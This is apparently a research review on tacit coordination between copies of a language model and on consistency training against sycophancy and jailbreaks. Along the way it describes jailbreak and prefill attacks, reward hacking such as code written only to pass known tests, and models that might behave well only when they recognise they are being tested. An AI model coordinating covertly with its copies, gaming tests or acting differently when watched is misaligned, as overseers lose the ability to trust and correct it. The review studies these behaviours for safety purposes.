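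Lowering the temperature also inflates agreement, without changing the model. Two copies with the first flower prompt match 46% of the time at temperature 1, about 65% at temperature 0.5 and, in theory, always at temperature 0. At temperature 0 the gain also becomes uninformative for identical prompts, because copies that already match every time cannot improve. Experimenters should therefore report the temperature and preferably test at more than one. Binder and colleagues took a model's single answer at temperature 0, but sampled each prompt 20 times at temperature 1 to measure how its answers were distributed. Aharon and colleagues ran their open models at the default temperature, which is realistic but makes it harder to compare models if their defaults differ.

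If the copies also have identical prompts, the test measures little more than sampling consistency. Listing the words in a different order for each copy helps, but the contexts of a copy that reviews code and a copy that answers emails differ much more than that. A better test would give the copies different roles and documents and count only pairs with different contexts.

Suppose ten reviewers each choose one of three words and split 7, 2 and 1, while ten email assistants split 2, 7 and 1 over the same words. Within either group, two copies agree 49% of the time. Between the groups, only 14 + 14 + 1 = 29 of the 100 possible pairs agree, and this is the rate that matters when a reviewer and an assistant need to coordinate.

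The hardest effect to remove is narrower output. Fine-tuning often makes a model's answers less varied, a change known as mode collapse, and less varied answers are easier to match and to predict. Binder and colleagues faced this problem when they asked whether a model had learned to predict itself or had just become more predictable. They corrected for it by comparing responses with the same entropy before and after training. Entropy measures how spread out a set of answers is, and its formula is

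H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of answer i. It is zero when one answer is certain and highest when all are equally likely. Binder and colleagues dropped some of the responses until the spread was equal, and their result survived.

Coordination tests could make a similar comparison by adjusting the temperature. The untrained copy with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has an entropy of about 1.30 bits. Training that concentrates its answers to 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 lowers this to 0.57 bits and raises agreement between two such copies from 46% to 81.5%. At a temperature of about 0.35, the untrained model has the same entropy and its copies agree 78% of the time, so a user could get nearly all of the apparent improvement by lowering the temperature.

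The same correction gives a very different result for copies in different contexts. If the second copy starts with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, cooling both untrained copies to 0.57 bits lowers their agreement from 35% to about 19%, because each gives its own most likely answer more often. If training leads both to say "rose" with probability 0.9, they agree 81.5% of the time. Narrower distributions can't account for that increase, so training must have made the copies' answers more alike across the two contexts. This could still be habit rather than skill, so the comparison needs to cover both instructions.

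### From single words to long tasks

Even a test that avoids all these problems would only measure coordination on short choices, where the experimenter has already listed the options and told the copies that matching is the goal. Two copies working on a large program would first have to notice that they faced a common choice, and then identify the same options.

Small failures also add up. If two copies agree on 95% of choices and a task needs 20 independent choices to match, they will succeed only about 36% of the time. Real choices are rarely independent, so the true figure could be much higher or lower, and we can't tell which from a score on single words.

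Some direct evidence suggests that short answers are a special case. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict features of their own one-word or one-number answers, such as the second character or whether a number would be even. The models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they had to predict the main character's name in a story they would write or the sentiment of a film review. Binder and colleagues suspect that a model predicts a short answer by internally simulating it, which would be much harder for a long one. A copy that coordinates by consulting its own inclinations could have the same limit, matching its partner on a short answer such as "rose" but failing to predict how that partner would organise a report.

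## One-shot games between copies of a language model

Most of the evidence on how copies coordinate comes from short games that they play once, without messages or feedback. Aharon and colleagues put the 28 questions from Amsterdam and Nottingham to more than 20 models. They give separate scores for two families of open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen:

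| City | Players | Pick | Coordinate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | People | 1.12 | 1.85 | 0.73 |
| Amsterdam | Llama | 2.02 | 2.24 | 0.22 |
| Amsterdam | Qwen | 1.77 | 1.92 | 0.15 |
| Nottingham | People | 1.20 | 2.18 | 0.98 |
| Nottingham | Llama | 2.21 | 2.50 | 0.29 |
| Nottingham | Qwen | 1.99 | 2.14 | 0.15 |

On the Nottingham questions, Llama models that were just picking an option agreed slightly more often than people who were trying to match. But the instruction to match helped the models much less than it helped people. On a question with five options, where random choice would produce 20% agreement, the instruction would raise Llama's agreement from 44% to 50%, a gain of 6 percentage points compared with 20 for people.

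### Habit and skill

On these questions, then, copies match mostly out of habit. Consistency training acts directly on habit, so it could plausibly raise the scores further without making copies better at responding to a reason to match.

Some of that habit may be a preference for the first option in the list. With only three shuffled orders, a model that always chose the first option would score about 2.3 (less if each version of a model had its own shuffled lists), higher than all but one of the models in the table. But Aharon and colleagues merged the answers of three Llama versions, and of two Qwen versions, before calculating the scores. Merging different distributions makes the answers less concentrated, so copies of a single version probably agree more often than the table shows.

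Ballestero and colleagues avoided the problem of position by asking open questions, such as "name any flower", with no list to choose from. They put 12 questions to 16 models, 50 times under each instruction, and to 301 people in the United States. These are the average rates at which two players gave the same answer:

| Players | Told only to pick | Rewarded for matching | Rewarded for differing |
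|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |

Habit is again much stronger in copies than in people. But here the incentive to match helps copies about as much as people, adding 14 points for copies and 17 for people. Because copies have less room to improve, the incentive removes a third of their remaining mismatches, compared with a fifth for people.

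Even this probably understates the effect on the models. The matching prompt included an instruction to think thoroughly, and the picking prompt did not. When Ballestero and colleagues added that instruction to the picking prompt, agreement fell from 57% to 45% among the 14 models that were still available. The same models agree about 73% of the time when matching is rewarded, so the incentive raises agreement by nearly 28 points when both prompts include the instruction.

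The individual answers are better evidence of coordination skill than the averages. When asked for any positive number, the models mostly said 7 or 42, and only 6% of their answers were 1. When they were rewarded for matching, 79% of their answers were 1. Similarly, the letter "e" rose from the fifth most common answer to the most common, with half of all answers. Giving their usual answers more consistently could not have produced either change, because the models switched to an answer that a partner was more likely to give.

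A plausible reason the incentive had so little effect in the multiple-choice tests is that numbers and letters have conventional answers and many of the Nottingham lists don't. One question offered champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing as a prize. People who were trying to coordinate settled on money and scored 4.33 out of 5. The models leaned towards chocolate and scored 2.71, slightly below the 2.80 they scored when they were only picking. If this explanation is right, much of the models' skill is knowing which answers are conventional, and it will be weaker where no convention exists.

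### Reasoning and shared background

More reasoning does not reliably help copies coordinate. Aharon and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of GPT-oss, a pair of open-weight models from OpenAI, and found that coordination did not clearly improve and sometimes declined. The larger model often wrote an increasingly elaborate rationale and then chose the first option in a shuffled list. When asked to choose among 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people favoured 2000, while many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number.

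An eccentric answer like that is a problem when the partner is a person, but copies could all choose 1979 because it is prime. Longer reasoning probably hurts copies instead because each sampled step is another chance for their reasoning to diverge. The results for open questions fit this explanation. Of the 16 models that Ballestero and colleagues tested, the ten that reason step by step before answering average 51% agreement when picking and about 70% when rewarded for matching. The other six average 70% and about 75%, so they agree more in both conditions, although the reward raises their agreement by much less.

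A prompt about culture was much more effective. It told the models that they were in Nottingham or Amsterdam and should choose as a local would. In the matching task, it added that their partner came from the same place. Qwen's score on the Amsterdam questions rose from 1.92 to 2.80 for coordinating and from 1.77 to 2.98 for picking, so its copies now agreed more often when they weren't trying to than when they were. On the question about times of the week, the models given the cultural prompt scored close to the maximum of 5 under every instruction, because nearly all of them answered Saturday night.

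The prompt therefore seems to act mainly on the copies' habits, by giving every copy the same extra context. This matters for predicting the effect of training, because a single shared sentence changed the match rate more than the instruction to match did, without changing any weights.

A different prompt recommended choosing the option least like the others. On the question listing four American states and Ontario, the models then chose Ontario almost every time when asked just to pick, scoring 4.96. When asked to coordinate, they scored only 2.86. Following the rule would have been enough for the copies to coordinate, but thinking about a partner apparently led some of them to depart from it.

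### Different roles and different models

All these copies had nearly identical prompts, so their agreement mostly reflects sampling consistency. Ballestero and colleagues came closer to testing agreement across contexts by giving 50 copies different characters to play, each with the age, gender, occupation, ethnicity and education of one human participant. These copies agreed less often than copies without characters under all three instructions, but they still matched more often than people did when matching was rewarded.

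Training for cross-context consistency might prevent this loss. But this is an awkward test of such training, because the prompt's instructions are to answer as a 31-year-old teacher would. A model that gave the same answer in every role would coordinate better but would not be following its instructions. Roles that have no bearing on the choice would make a fairer test.

Only part of the agreement between copies depends on shared weights. When matching is rewarded, pairs of different models match 52% of the time, 20 points less than copies but 21 points more than people. Aharon and colleagues also found that restricting a group to one family of models improved coordination, which they attribute to less varied output. They found the opposite when they combined people's answers with those of the larger GPT-oss model, whose habits differ from people's. The coordination score was lower than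 for people alone, by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham.

The squared difference between two models' answer distributions is twice the gap between their self-agreement and their agreement with each other. It is 2 × (0.58 − 0.36), or 0.44, when the models simply pick an answer and 2 × (0.72 − 0.52), or 0.40, when they are trying to match. The models therefore match more often in the second case mainly because each one concentrates its answers more, while their distributions stay almost as far apart. If copies in different contexts behave like different models, an instruction to match will not bring their favourite answers together, so consistency training could still help.

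### Games with other payoffs

Sinishaw and colleagues tested 13 models in games with a wider range of payoffs. Each copy saw the payoff table, was told that its counterpart ran the same model, and had to maximise its own reward. It answered with a probability for each action. The researchers rotated the action labels so that a preference for the first one would not look like coordination. They used seven scored two-player games, with two to ten actions, and further games for teams. The experiments totalled about 53,000 runs.

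The score compares the joint payoff a that the copies achieved with three benchmarks. N is the joint payoff in the worst symmetric equilibrium, meaning the worst Nash equilibrium in which both players follow the same strategy. O is the best possible joint payoff and W is the worst:

s = (a − N) / (O − N) if a is at least N,

s = (a − N) / (N − W) if a is below N.

A score of 1 is the best outcome and −1 the worst. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of the seven games. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four, and between 0.47 and 0.60 in the other three. Most of the 11 open-weight models made only partial gains, and their size did not predict how well they did.

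Sinishaw and colleagues treat a score above zero as a sign of coordination, but its meaning depends on the game. In a matching game with ten equally good actions, the worst symmetric equilibrium is random choice, which succeeds 10% of the time. Copies that match 55% of the time score 0.5. They match more often than chance, but habit alone could explain this.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a positive score is much easier to get. The only equilibrium is for both to defect. With Hofstadter's payoffs, two defectors earn $2 between them, two cooperators earn $6, and a mixed pair earns $5. If each copy tosses a coin, their average joint payoff is (6 + 5 + 5 + 2) / 4, or $4.50, so they score (4.5 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 0.625 without coordinating. Most models scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in this game. The benchmark's payoffs may differ from Hofstadter's, but copies can get a positive score without coordinating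 in any game where one-sided cooperation raises the total.

The results are clearest in the game that rewards copies for choosing differently. Several open-weight models, including the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, scored below −0.5. In the two-action version, that would mean the copies chose differently less than a quarter of the time, compared with half the time if they had tossed coins.

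GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in this game. Two copies that follow the same strategy can't choose differently more often than they would by choosing at random, so they can't score above zero if every mismatch earns the same number of points. The copies of GPT-5.6 Luna must therefore have behaved differently, which required some difference between their prompts.

Sinishaw and colleagues say the open-weight models failed because the copies had no player number to break the tie, but they queried the copies as Player 1 and Player 2. The stronger models probably used those numbers, with a rule such as "Player 1 takes the first action", and the weaker ones didn't. If so, the best-performing copies in the benchmark were those that responded to their roles, and training a model to ignore its role would have lowered its score.

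Copies without a role to use can still give different answers more often by randomising properly. Ballestero and colleagues had models list up to 100 valid answers and then choose one at random. Two copies agreed 12% of the time, compared with 26% when the same models were told to differ and left to find their own method. The models' written reasoning usually included the right idea of choosing something obscure, but the copies often chose the same obscure thing. When asked for a shape that a partner would not name, the models answered "pentagon" 20% of the time.

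### Telling a model that its partner is a copy

Every model in the benchmark by Sinishaw and colleagues was told that it was playing with a copy of itself. No version of the games named a different partner, so the scores can't show whether this information helped.

Ballestero and colleagues varied what the models were told about their partner. The standard prompt describes the partner as "another LLM", and one variation describes a person using an identical copy of the model. This variation raised agreement by 1.7 points when the game rewarded matching and lowered it by 2.0 points when the game rewarded differing. Both effects are statistically significant but very small. The change was much larger in the models' written reasoning, where they referred more often to an answer that would be obvious to anyone solving the problem and less often to what would come to a partner's mind.

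Perhaps knowing who the partner is adds little because "Paris" is a good answer with any partner. This knowledge should matter more in a prisoner's dilemma, since a copy that reasons like Hofstadter cooperates only if it expects its partner to cooperate too.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a prisoner's dilemma and a score from 0% to 100% for their similarity to the other player. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With the score, six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a similarity of 80%, but stopped cooperating above that. Each rate comes from only ten samples, so small differences between rates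 mean little, but a change from never cooperating to always cooperating is unlikely to be due to chance.

The models' reasoning differed in the same way as Hofstadter's and Nagel's. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the partner as a separate decision-maker whose choice was already fixed. Other models used the similarity score as the probability that the partner would do whatever they did. They usually presented cooperation as the best choice for themselves and seldom mentioned the total payoff.

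The models' arithmetic makes cooperation easier to justify than in the earlier example, where it was the better choice only if a copy put the chance of agreement, c, above 71%. That figure assumes that a partner who doesn't make the same choice makes the opposite one. The models more often assumed that such a partner would defect regardless. With Hofstadter's payoffs, cooperating then earns 3c on average and defecting earns 1 whatever c is, so the threshold falls to one third.

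But the models were poor judges of whether the similarity score was meaningful. Kundu and colleagues told them that it came from a particular test, such as a set of moral dilemmas, an expert-level exam or a series of coin tosses. Agreement on coin tosses does not predict how a partner will play, yet Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to it much as they did to agreement on the other tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly recognised it as noise, but still cooperated in roughly 25% and 67% of runs, respectively, when the coin-toss score reached 100%.

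Models also overestimated similarity when they judged it themselves. After reading another model's answers and explanations on the expert-level exam, they typically rated that model as highly similar to themselves, though the two models' answers agreed much less often than the ratings implied. Pairs given the actual agreement rate almost always defected, while pairs given the inflated estimates cooperated much more.

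Consistency training changes how often copies actually agree, but these models responded to statements about agreement in their prompts, whether or not those statements were true. Training might therefore not change cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma if the copies are given no information that they have become more alike. A developer could also get more cooperation from a model without this training just by stating in the prompt that its partner is similar.

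Sharing weights may not be what makes copies cooperate. According to Kundu and colleagues, Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026) told models whether their partner would reach the same conclusion, and found that cooperation depended on models expecting their partner to reason as they did, rather than on having the same underlying model.

### Larger groups and repeated rounds

Coordination worsens quickly when more copies have to take part. Sinishaw and colleagues put four to six copies into two teams and scored them in a similar way. With two actions, only two of the 11 open-weight models scored above zero in the team coordination game, at 0.13 each. With three actions, one of them, Gemma 4 e4B, fell to −0.12, and nearly every model scored below zero in nearly every game. The exception was a game in which each team had to reach a target number of contributors. Scores in that game stayed near or above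 zero.

The team games also have different rules, so the decline can't be attributed to group size alone. In team coordination, for example, the payoff depends on how similarly the two teams divide their choices. Sinishaw and colleagues also left out Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna, the two strongest models in the two-player games, because of the cost. The results therefore don't show whether the best models would have done well in the team games.

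There is a theoretical reason to expect trouble, though. Kundu and colleagues analyse players who believe that each partner will follow their own change of mind with probability b. If b is 0, this is ordinary Nash reasoning, and if b is 1, the players reason as exact copies. In a stable outcome with n players, each player's payoff falls short of the best they could all get by choosing alike by at most

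R(1 − bⁿ⁻¹),

where R is the difference between a player's highest and lowest possible payoffs. At b = 0.95, the shortfall is at most 5% of that range for two players, but it could be as much as 37% for ten. In their experiments, too, similarity scores produced much less cooperation when a game had more than two players.

Large groups can still reach agreement if they get feedback. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, paired copies from groups of 24 and had each copy choose one of ten letters. A match raised both copies' scores and a mismatch lowered them. Each copy had a record of its last five rounds, including its partners' choices, but wasn't told that it belonged to a group. Copies mostly failed to match in early rounds, but for three of the four models, the whole group had settled on one letter by about the fifteenth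 round. Groups of up to 200 copies also reached agreement.

In repeated games, a copy learns something from every partner's choice, so the copies are not strictly coordinating without communication. But a low match rate in a one-shot game does not limit how well the same copies could coordinate over repeated encounters. They also do not need to start with a shared preference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant preference among the ten letters on its first move, yet its groups settled on some letters more often than others. Ashery and colleagues suggest that this collective bias comes from the repeated interactions, as copies respond to different histories of success and failure.

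A test that starts every copy with an empty history would miss such a bias. Consistency training might still affect it by changing how copies respond to the same mixed record, but only if the training included such records.

### Comparing one model with another

None of these experiments trained a model to be more consistent and then repeated the games. The nearest substitute is to compare different models. Across the 16 models that Ballestero and colleagues tested, those whose copies agreed more often when simply picking an answer also tended to match more often when trying to. The correlation between the two rates is about 0.67, and each 10 percentage points of extra agreement when picking went with about 4 extra points when matching was rewarded. Two models at the extremes account for much of this relationship, and without them the correlation is about 0.40.

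Some models depart widely from the pattern. Copies of Claude 4 Sonnet agreed 89% of the time when simply picking an option but only 79% when rewarded for matching. Copies of a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model went from 37% to 74%, the same rate GPT-4o reached from 54%. Evidently, models can match often without strong habits, and an incentive to match doesn't always raise the rate of models that have them.

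The models also differ in size, training data and default temperature, which was 0.5 for eight of them and 1 for the other eight. Any of these differences could affect both rates.

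## What consistency training changes in a model

Researchers who train models for consistency compare each model with its own earlier version, which avoids most of the differences that complicate comparisons between separate models. They measure flattery and safety rather than coordination, but their results show which answers the training makes more alike, and in which contexts.

### The objective

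Ordinary fine-tuning pushes a model's answer towards one that somebody has supplied. Consistency training pushes it towards the model's own answer to another version of the prompt. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write the general objective as

L = E[d(f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂))].

Here x is a request, and τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of presenting it. If the request is "What is 2 + 2?", τ₁ might leave it unchanged and τ₂ add that a maths expert usually answers 5. The function f picks out what the developer wants to keep the same, such as the answer or the network's internal state, and d measures the distance between the two results. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the average distance.

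The formula does not include correct answers, so no one has to collect them for training. However, a model could also get a perfect score by refusing every request, so practical methods tie the training to something the model already does.

### Copying the answer to a clean prompt

James Chua and colleagues introduced bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) in 2024. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) explains it with the same sum. The developer asks the model the plain question (the clean prompt) and records its answer, "4". The developer then adds the misleading remark about the expert to make a wrapped prompt, and fine-tunes the model to answer that prompt with the recorded "4".

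The recorded answers must come from the model being trained. When Irpan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, its score on a general knowledge exam fell from 90% to 66%.

*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) gives the BCT loss as

L = −Σ log π(y | x),

where y is the recorded answer, π(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to it, and the sum runs over the wrapped prompts x. If the developer samples the recorded answers at temperature 1, the average loss is lowest when the model spreads its answers to a wrapped prompt exactly as it did for the clean one. In the flower example, let the plain question be the clean prompt and the bulb grower's emails the wrapper. Complete training would give the second copy the first copy's probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the two would match 46% of the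 time instead of 35%. Neither has to become more predictable than the clean prompt already made it.

If the developer instead records only the most likely answer, the target is always "rose", so the second copy learns to say "rose" almost every time. It then matches a copy with the clean prompt about 60% of the time and nearly always matches another copy with the wrapper.

### Matching internal states

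Irpan and colleagues' own method, activation consistency training, or ACT, works inside the network. A language model processes text in layers, and for each token it carries a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. ACT trains the model to produce nearly the same numbers for the wrapped prompt as it originally produced for the clean one. Its loss is the average, over layers l and token positions t, of

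‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²,

where h is the residual stream of the model in training and h₀ is that of the untrained model. The comparison covers only the ending that the two prompts share, because the remark about the expert has no counterpart in the clean prompt. The words "What is 2 + 2?" are the same in both, but the model's internal state while reading them differs if it has just read the remark.

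Before training, Irpan and colleagues checked whether matching these states would help. They copied the clean states directly into a small Gemma 2 model as it read the wrapped prompt. The model then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. When they copied the states at a single layer, the rate rose only to 65%.

As BCT made a Gemma 3 model's answers more alike, the model's internal states moved further apart. ACT brought the states together but hardly reduced BCT's loss. Two copies can therefore learn to give the same answer while processing their prompts quite differently, so their agreement on the trained answers may not extend to every other choice.

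### Voting across phrasings

BCT needs one prompt as the reference. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a vote. The method presents each question in 4 to 15 phrasings and takes the model's most likely answer to each. If more than half of the answers agree, the majority answer becomes the target for all the phrasings, and a second part of the loss pulls the model's predictions on phrasings where it is less confident towards its predictions where it is more confident. The method skips questions with no majority answer.

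Hejabi and colleagues tested this on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and 11 sets of classification questions. Average agreement between phrasings rose from 66.9% to 78.5%. Their measure has the same formula as the coordination index, with phrasings in place of players, so it gives the chance that two copies given different wordings of a question would produce the same answer at temperature 0. Agreement also rose on phrasings left out of training. When they trained on one set of questions and tested on another, agreement rose in 64 of 80 combinations, and the average gain across all 80 was 7.5 percentage points.

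An older method, swarm distillation, trains the model to move its answer probabilities for each phrasing of a question towards the average across all phrasings. In the same tests, it lowered agreement by 0.4 points. Full averaging would have given every phrasing the same most likely answer, so the training evidently fell far short of that. Voting has a more demanding target, because its loss is lowest when the model gives the majority answer with certainty for every phrasing.

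### Results against sycophancy and jailbreaks

To train against sycophancy, Irpan and colleagues used questions in which the user favours a wrong answer. They also trained against jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, for instance as role-play. For this they kept only requests that the model refused when asked plainly and answered when the request was in disguise, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples. Some of their results are:

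| Model | Test | Untrained | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Avoids the user's wrong answer | 49% | 62% | 64% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Avoids the user's wrong answer | 68% | 80% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Avoids the user's wrong answer | 86% | 89% | 87% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Complies with jailbreaks | 54% | 2% | 17% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Complies with jailbreaks | 76% | 11% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Complies with jailbreaks | 68% | 3% | 52% |

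The methods did about equally well against sycophancy, but BCT did much better against jailbreaks. Sycophancy training changed accuracy on ordinary exam questions by no more than 2.5 points. Jailbreak training had a larger side effect. On one benchmark of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, Gemini answered 98% before BCT and 73% afterwards. Every jailbreak training target was a refusal, and the model learned to refuse too broadly.

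These tests only partly measure consistency. A model can avoid the wrong answer a user suggests and still choose a different option than it did without the suggestion, so a score of 80% does not mean that copies with and without the suggestion give the same answer 80% of the time.

### How far the training carries over

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, trained a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model against one problem at a time and tested it on others. Besides sycophancy and jailbreaks, they measured signs of frustration when a user keeps rejecting the model's answers, on a scale from 0 to 10. They also measured prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply, such as "Yes, absolutely". Lower is better in every column:

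| Training | Sycophancy, relative to untrained | Complies with jailbreaks | Frustration | Extra compliance after a prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 49% | 4.50 | 52 points |
| Against sycophancy | 0.04 | 47% | 5.91 | 34 points |
| Against jailbreaks (BCT) | 0.42 | 51% | 0.81 | 34 points |
| Against frustration (BCT) | 0.94 | 87% | 0.54 | 40 points |

The sycophancy row uses a variant of ACT that matches states in another part of the network. Training against jailbreaks more than halved sycophancy, though none of the training prompts involved it. Oddly, the same training had no effect on jailbreaks in this test. Training against frustration taught the model to stay calm and keep engaging with the user, and it then complied with far more harmful requests. Gautam and colleagues picked their strongest results for this comparison and used a single model, so the table shows that training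 against one behavior can improve or worsen another, but it gives little evidence of how often.

They also studied misbehaviour that appears only under certain conditions. Fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful material, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave broadly. Developers can limit this by training with an instruction that describes the bad behaviour, which ties the misbehaviour to that instruction. The model then behaves well unless somebody restores the instruction.

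Gautam and colleagues used the instruction as the wrapper and the model's good answers without it as the targets. After BCT, misbehaviour under the instruction fell to near zero in three models. It also fell under paraphrases and indirect hints. This is good evidence that the training can remove a large difference between two contexts, and that the effect extends beyond the exact wording of the instruction.

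### When consistency makes a fault worse

In all of these experiments the model gave acceptable answers in at least one context. Africa and Mani tested what happens when it may not. They built 108 deliberately misaligned models from seven open-weight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, each with one of four faults:

- Reward hacking, in which the model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, for example by writing code that only passes the known tests.
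- Emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that follows narrow harmful training.
- Sycophancy, here the habit of confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.
- Spurious correlation, such as judging a restaurant review by whether it mentions "ambiance".

They then applied seven methods. Five of them generate new training answers:

- Self-confidence draws three answers and keeps the one that the model finds most probable.
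- Diverse decoding produces answers by several sampling procedures and keeps the favourite of a separate ranking model.
- Multi-view consistency asks for an answer in three formats and keeps it only if the standard one agrees with at least one other.
- Self-refinement has the model revise its own draft.
- Self-rewarding has the model grade its answer, and includes the grade in the training text.

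The other two methods are BCT and ACT. Only BCT, ACT and multi-view consistency compare answers to different prompts, so "consistency training" here includes much more than cross-context consistency.

| Fault | Runs in which it became less common, all methods | Average change with BCT | Average change with ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −48.5 points | −55.2 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.5 points | −17.2 points |
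| Spurious correlation | 50% | −13.2 points | +9.5 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 points | +18.8 points |

The increase in sycophancy with BCT could be due to chance, but the increase with ACT is too regular for that. Irpan and colleagues found a decrease because their models were usually not sycophantic on clean prompts. Africa and Mani's models often were, so training on their clean answers reinforced the sycophancy. Willingness to comply with harmful requests, which had been almost zero, also rose slightly in 489 of 494 runs.

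Africa and Mani prove that drawing several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one increases misalignment if higher-scoring answers are more likely to be misaligned, and that drawing more answers never weakens this effect. Selection reduces misalignment if higher-scoring answers are less likely to be misaligned. Suppose half of a model's answers score high, and that 60% of those and 20% of the rest are sycophantic. A single answer is sycophantic 40% of the time. Keeping the higher-scoring of two answers raises this to 50%, and keeping the highest-scoring of three raises it to 55%.

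The same reasoning applies to any feature of an answer, including which flower it names. If the score is the model's own probability for the answer, the highest-scoring of three answers to the plain question is "rose" whenever at least one of them is "rose", which happens 93.6% of the time. Two copies trained to reproduce these selections would match 88% of the time on that prompt, up from 46%. In the bulb grower's context the procedure favours "tulip" instead, so a copy in one context would match a copy in the other only 16% of the time, down from 35%.

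In the experiments, though, selection explained little of the change in reward hacking. Scores were only weakly related to misalignment, and keeping a single unselected answer worked about as well as choosing among as many as sixteen. Africa and Mani also ran a control that trained the model on its single most likely answer to each prompt, without scoring or selection. Reward hacking fell in 70% of these runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, similar to the results for the methods that generate answers. Sycophancy did not rise, which suggests that selecting or revising answers is what increases it.

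Training a model on its own outputs therefore explains much of these methods' effect on the less stable faults. This control lowered reward hacking by an average of only 7 points, so it doesn't explain the much larger reductions from BCT and ACT. Coordination studies need the same control, because training on the most likely answer would make copies agree more often even without any comparison between prompts.

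### The case for training on agreement

Pres and colleagues favour training for self-consistency mainly because some failures can't be seen in a single response. A model that tells one user that too much MSG is bad for them and another that MSG is perfectly safe may sound reasonable both times, and the problem appears only when someone compares the answers. Judging whether two answers agree is also often easier than writing the right one. They hope that general training of this kind would extend to relationships between prompts that the developer never listed, much as training on some instructions helps models follow others. These are arguments from a position paper, not experimental results.

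Pres and colleagues use an objective that scores a pair of answers 0 if they are consistent and −1 if they aren't. When "consistent" means "the same", the average score is M − 1, where M is the probability that the two answers match. They observe that reinforcement learning on such a score amounts to a fully cooperative game in which each prompt is a separate agent. Training this way would in effect reward copies in different contexts for making the same choice without communicating. This is the most direct link between consistency training and tacit coordination in any of these papers. The training would build a habit of making the same choice, since the prompts need not mention a partner.

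Africa and Mani's results are a serious warning against applying consistency training indiscriminately, because a score for agreement rewards bad habits as much as good ones. Pres and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They expect that a model might satisfy the score with evasive answers, and propose also rewarding helpfulness and specificity. That would address evasion but might not address sycophancy, since sycophantic answers often look helpful. Irpan and colleagues train only where the clean answer is already good, which seems more reliable.

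The risk also depends on the model's earlier training. Sycophancy rose by about 20 points in Llama models without instruction tuning but stayed about the same in the instruction-tuned versions. Africa and Mani recommend removing stable faults before consistency training and testing again afterward.

Pres and colleagues themselves raise a further objection, that consistency across many contexts might encourage a model to form a stable representation of itself. Such a model might recognise when someone is testing it and behave well only then. They think consistent models would still be easier to oversee on the whole. An accurate self-representation could also help a copy predict what another copy will choose, which would improve its skill at coordinating as well as its habits. However, they offer no evidence that such a representation forms.

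### Spread, roles and arbitrary choices

None of these papers measured how widely a model's answers were spread before and after consistency training. Irpan and colleagues come closest. They observed that after BCT, Gemini tended to refuse jailbreaks directly, while after ACT it gave more explanation and sometimes played along without providing anything harmful. They suggest that BCT makes responses less varied because it trains on specific words. This is plausible, but the BCT loss doesn't require responses to be less varied, and a developer could probably avoid most of the narrowing by sampling the targets at temperature 1. Voting and selection by confidence should narrow the answers much more. Since concentration and invariance affect the match probability separately, a coordination study would have to measure both.

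The nearest evidence on roles is Gautam and colleagues' test of personas. They gave a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model up to 32 biographical facts about a figure such as Stalin or Marie Curie, then asked the model its name and what it was known for. With 32 facts, the untrained model adopted the identity more than 90% of the time. BCT that used only facts about Hitler reduced this to zero for all 44 figures, and training on Gandhi had the same effect. The training therefore generalized across figures, but none of the methods worked when the facts came after the question instead of before it.

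The author and reviewer roles come from instructions that the copies are supposed to follow. Neither role is a distorted version of the other, so there is no clean prompt to copy. A developer could still ask both copies the same question about a piece of code and train on a vote or on pairwise agreement. According to Gautam and colleagues, the rate-matching method also relaxes the need for exact pairs of prompts. Pres and colleagues' framework allows answers to stay the same in some respects and vary with the user's group in others, and a developer could adapt it to roles. But none of these papers reports training or testing copies with different roles.

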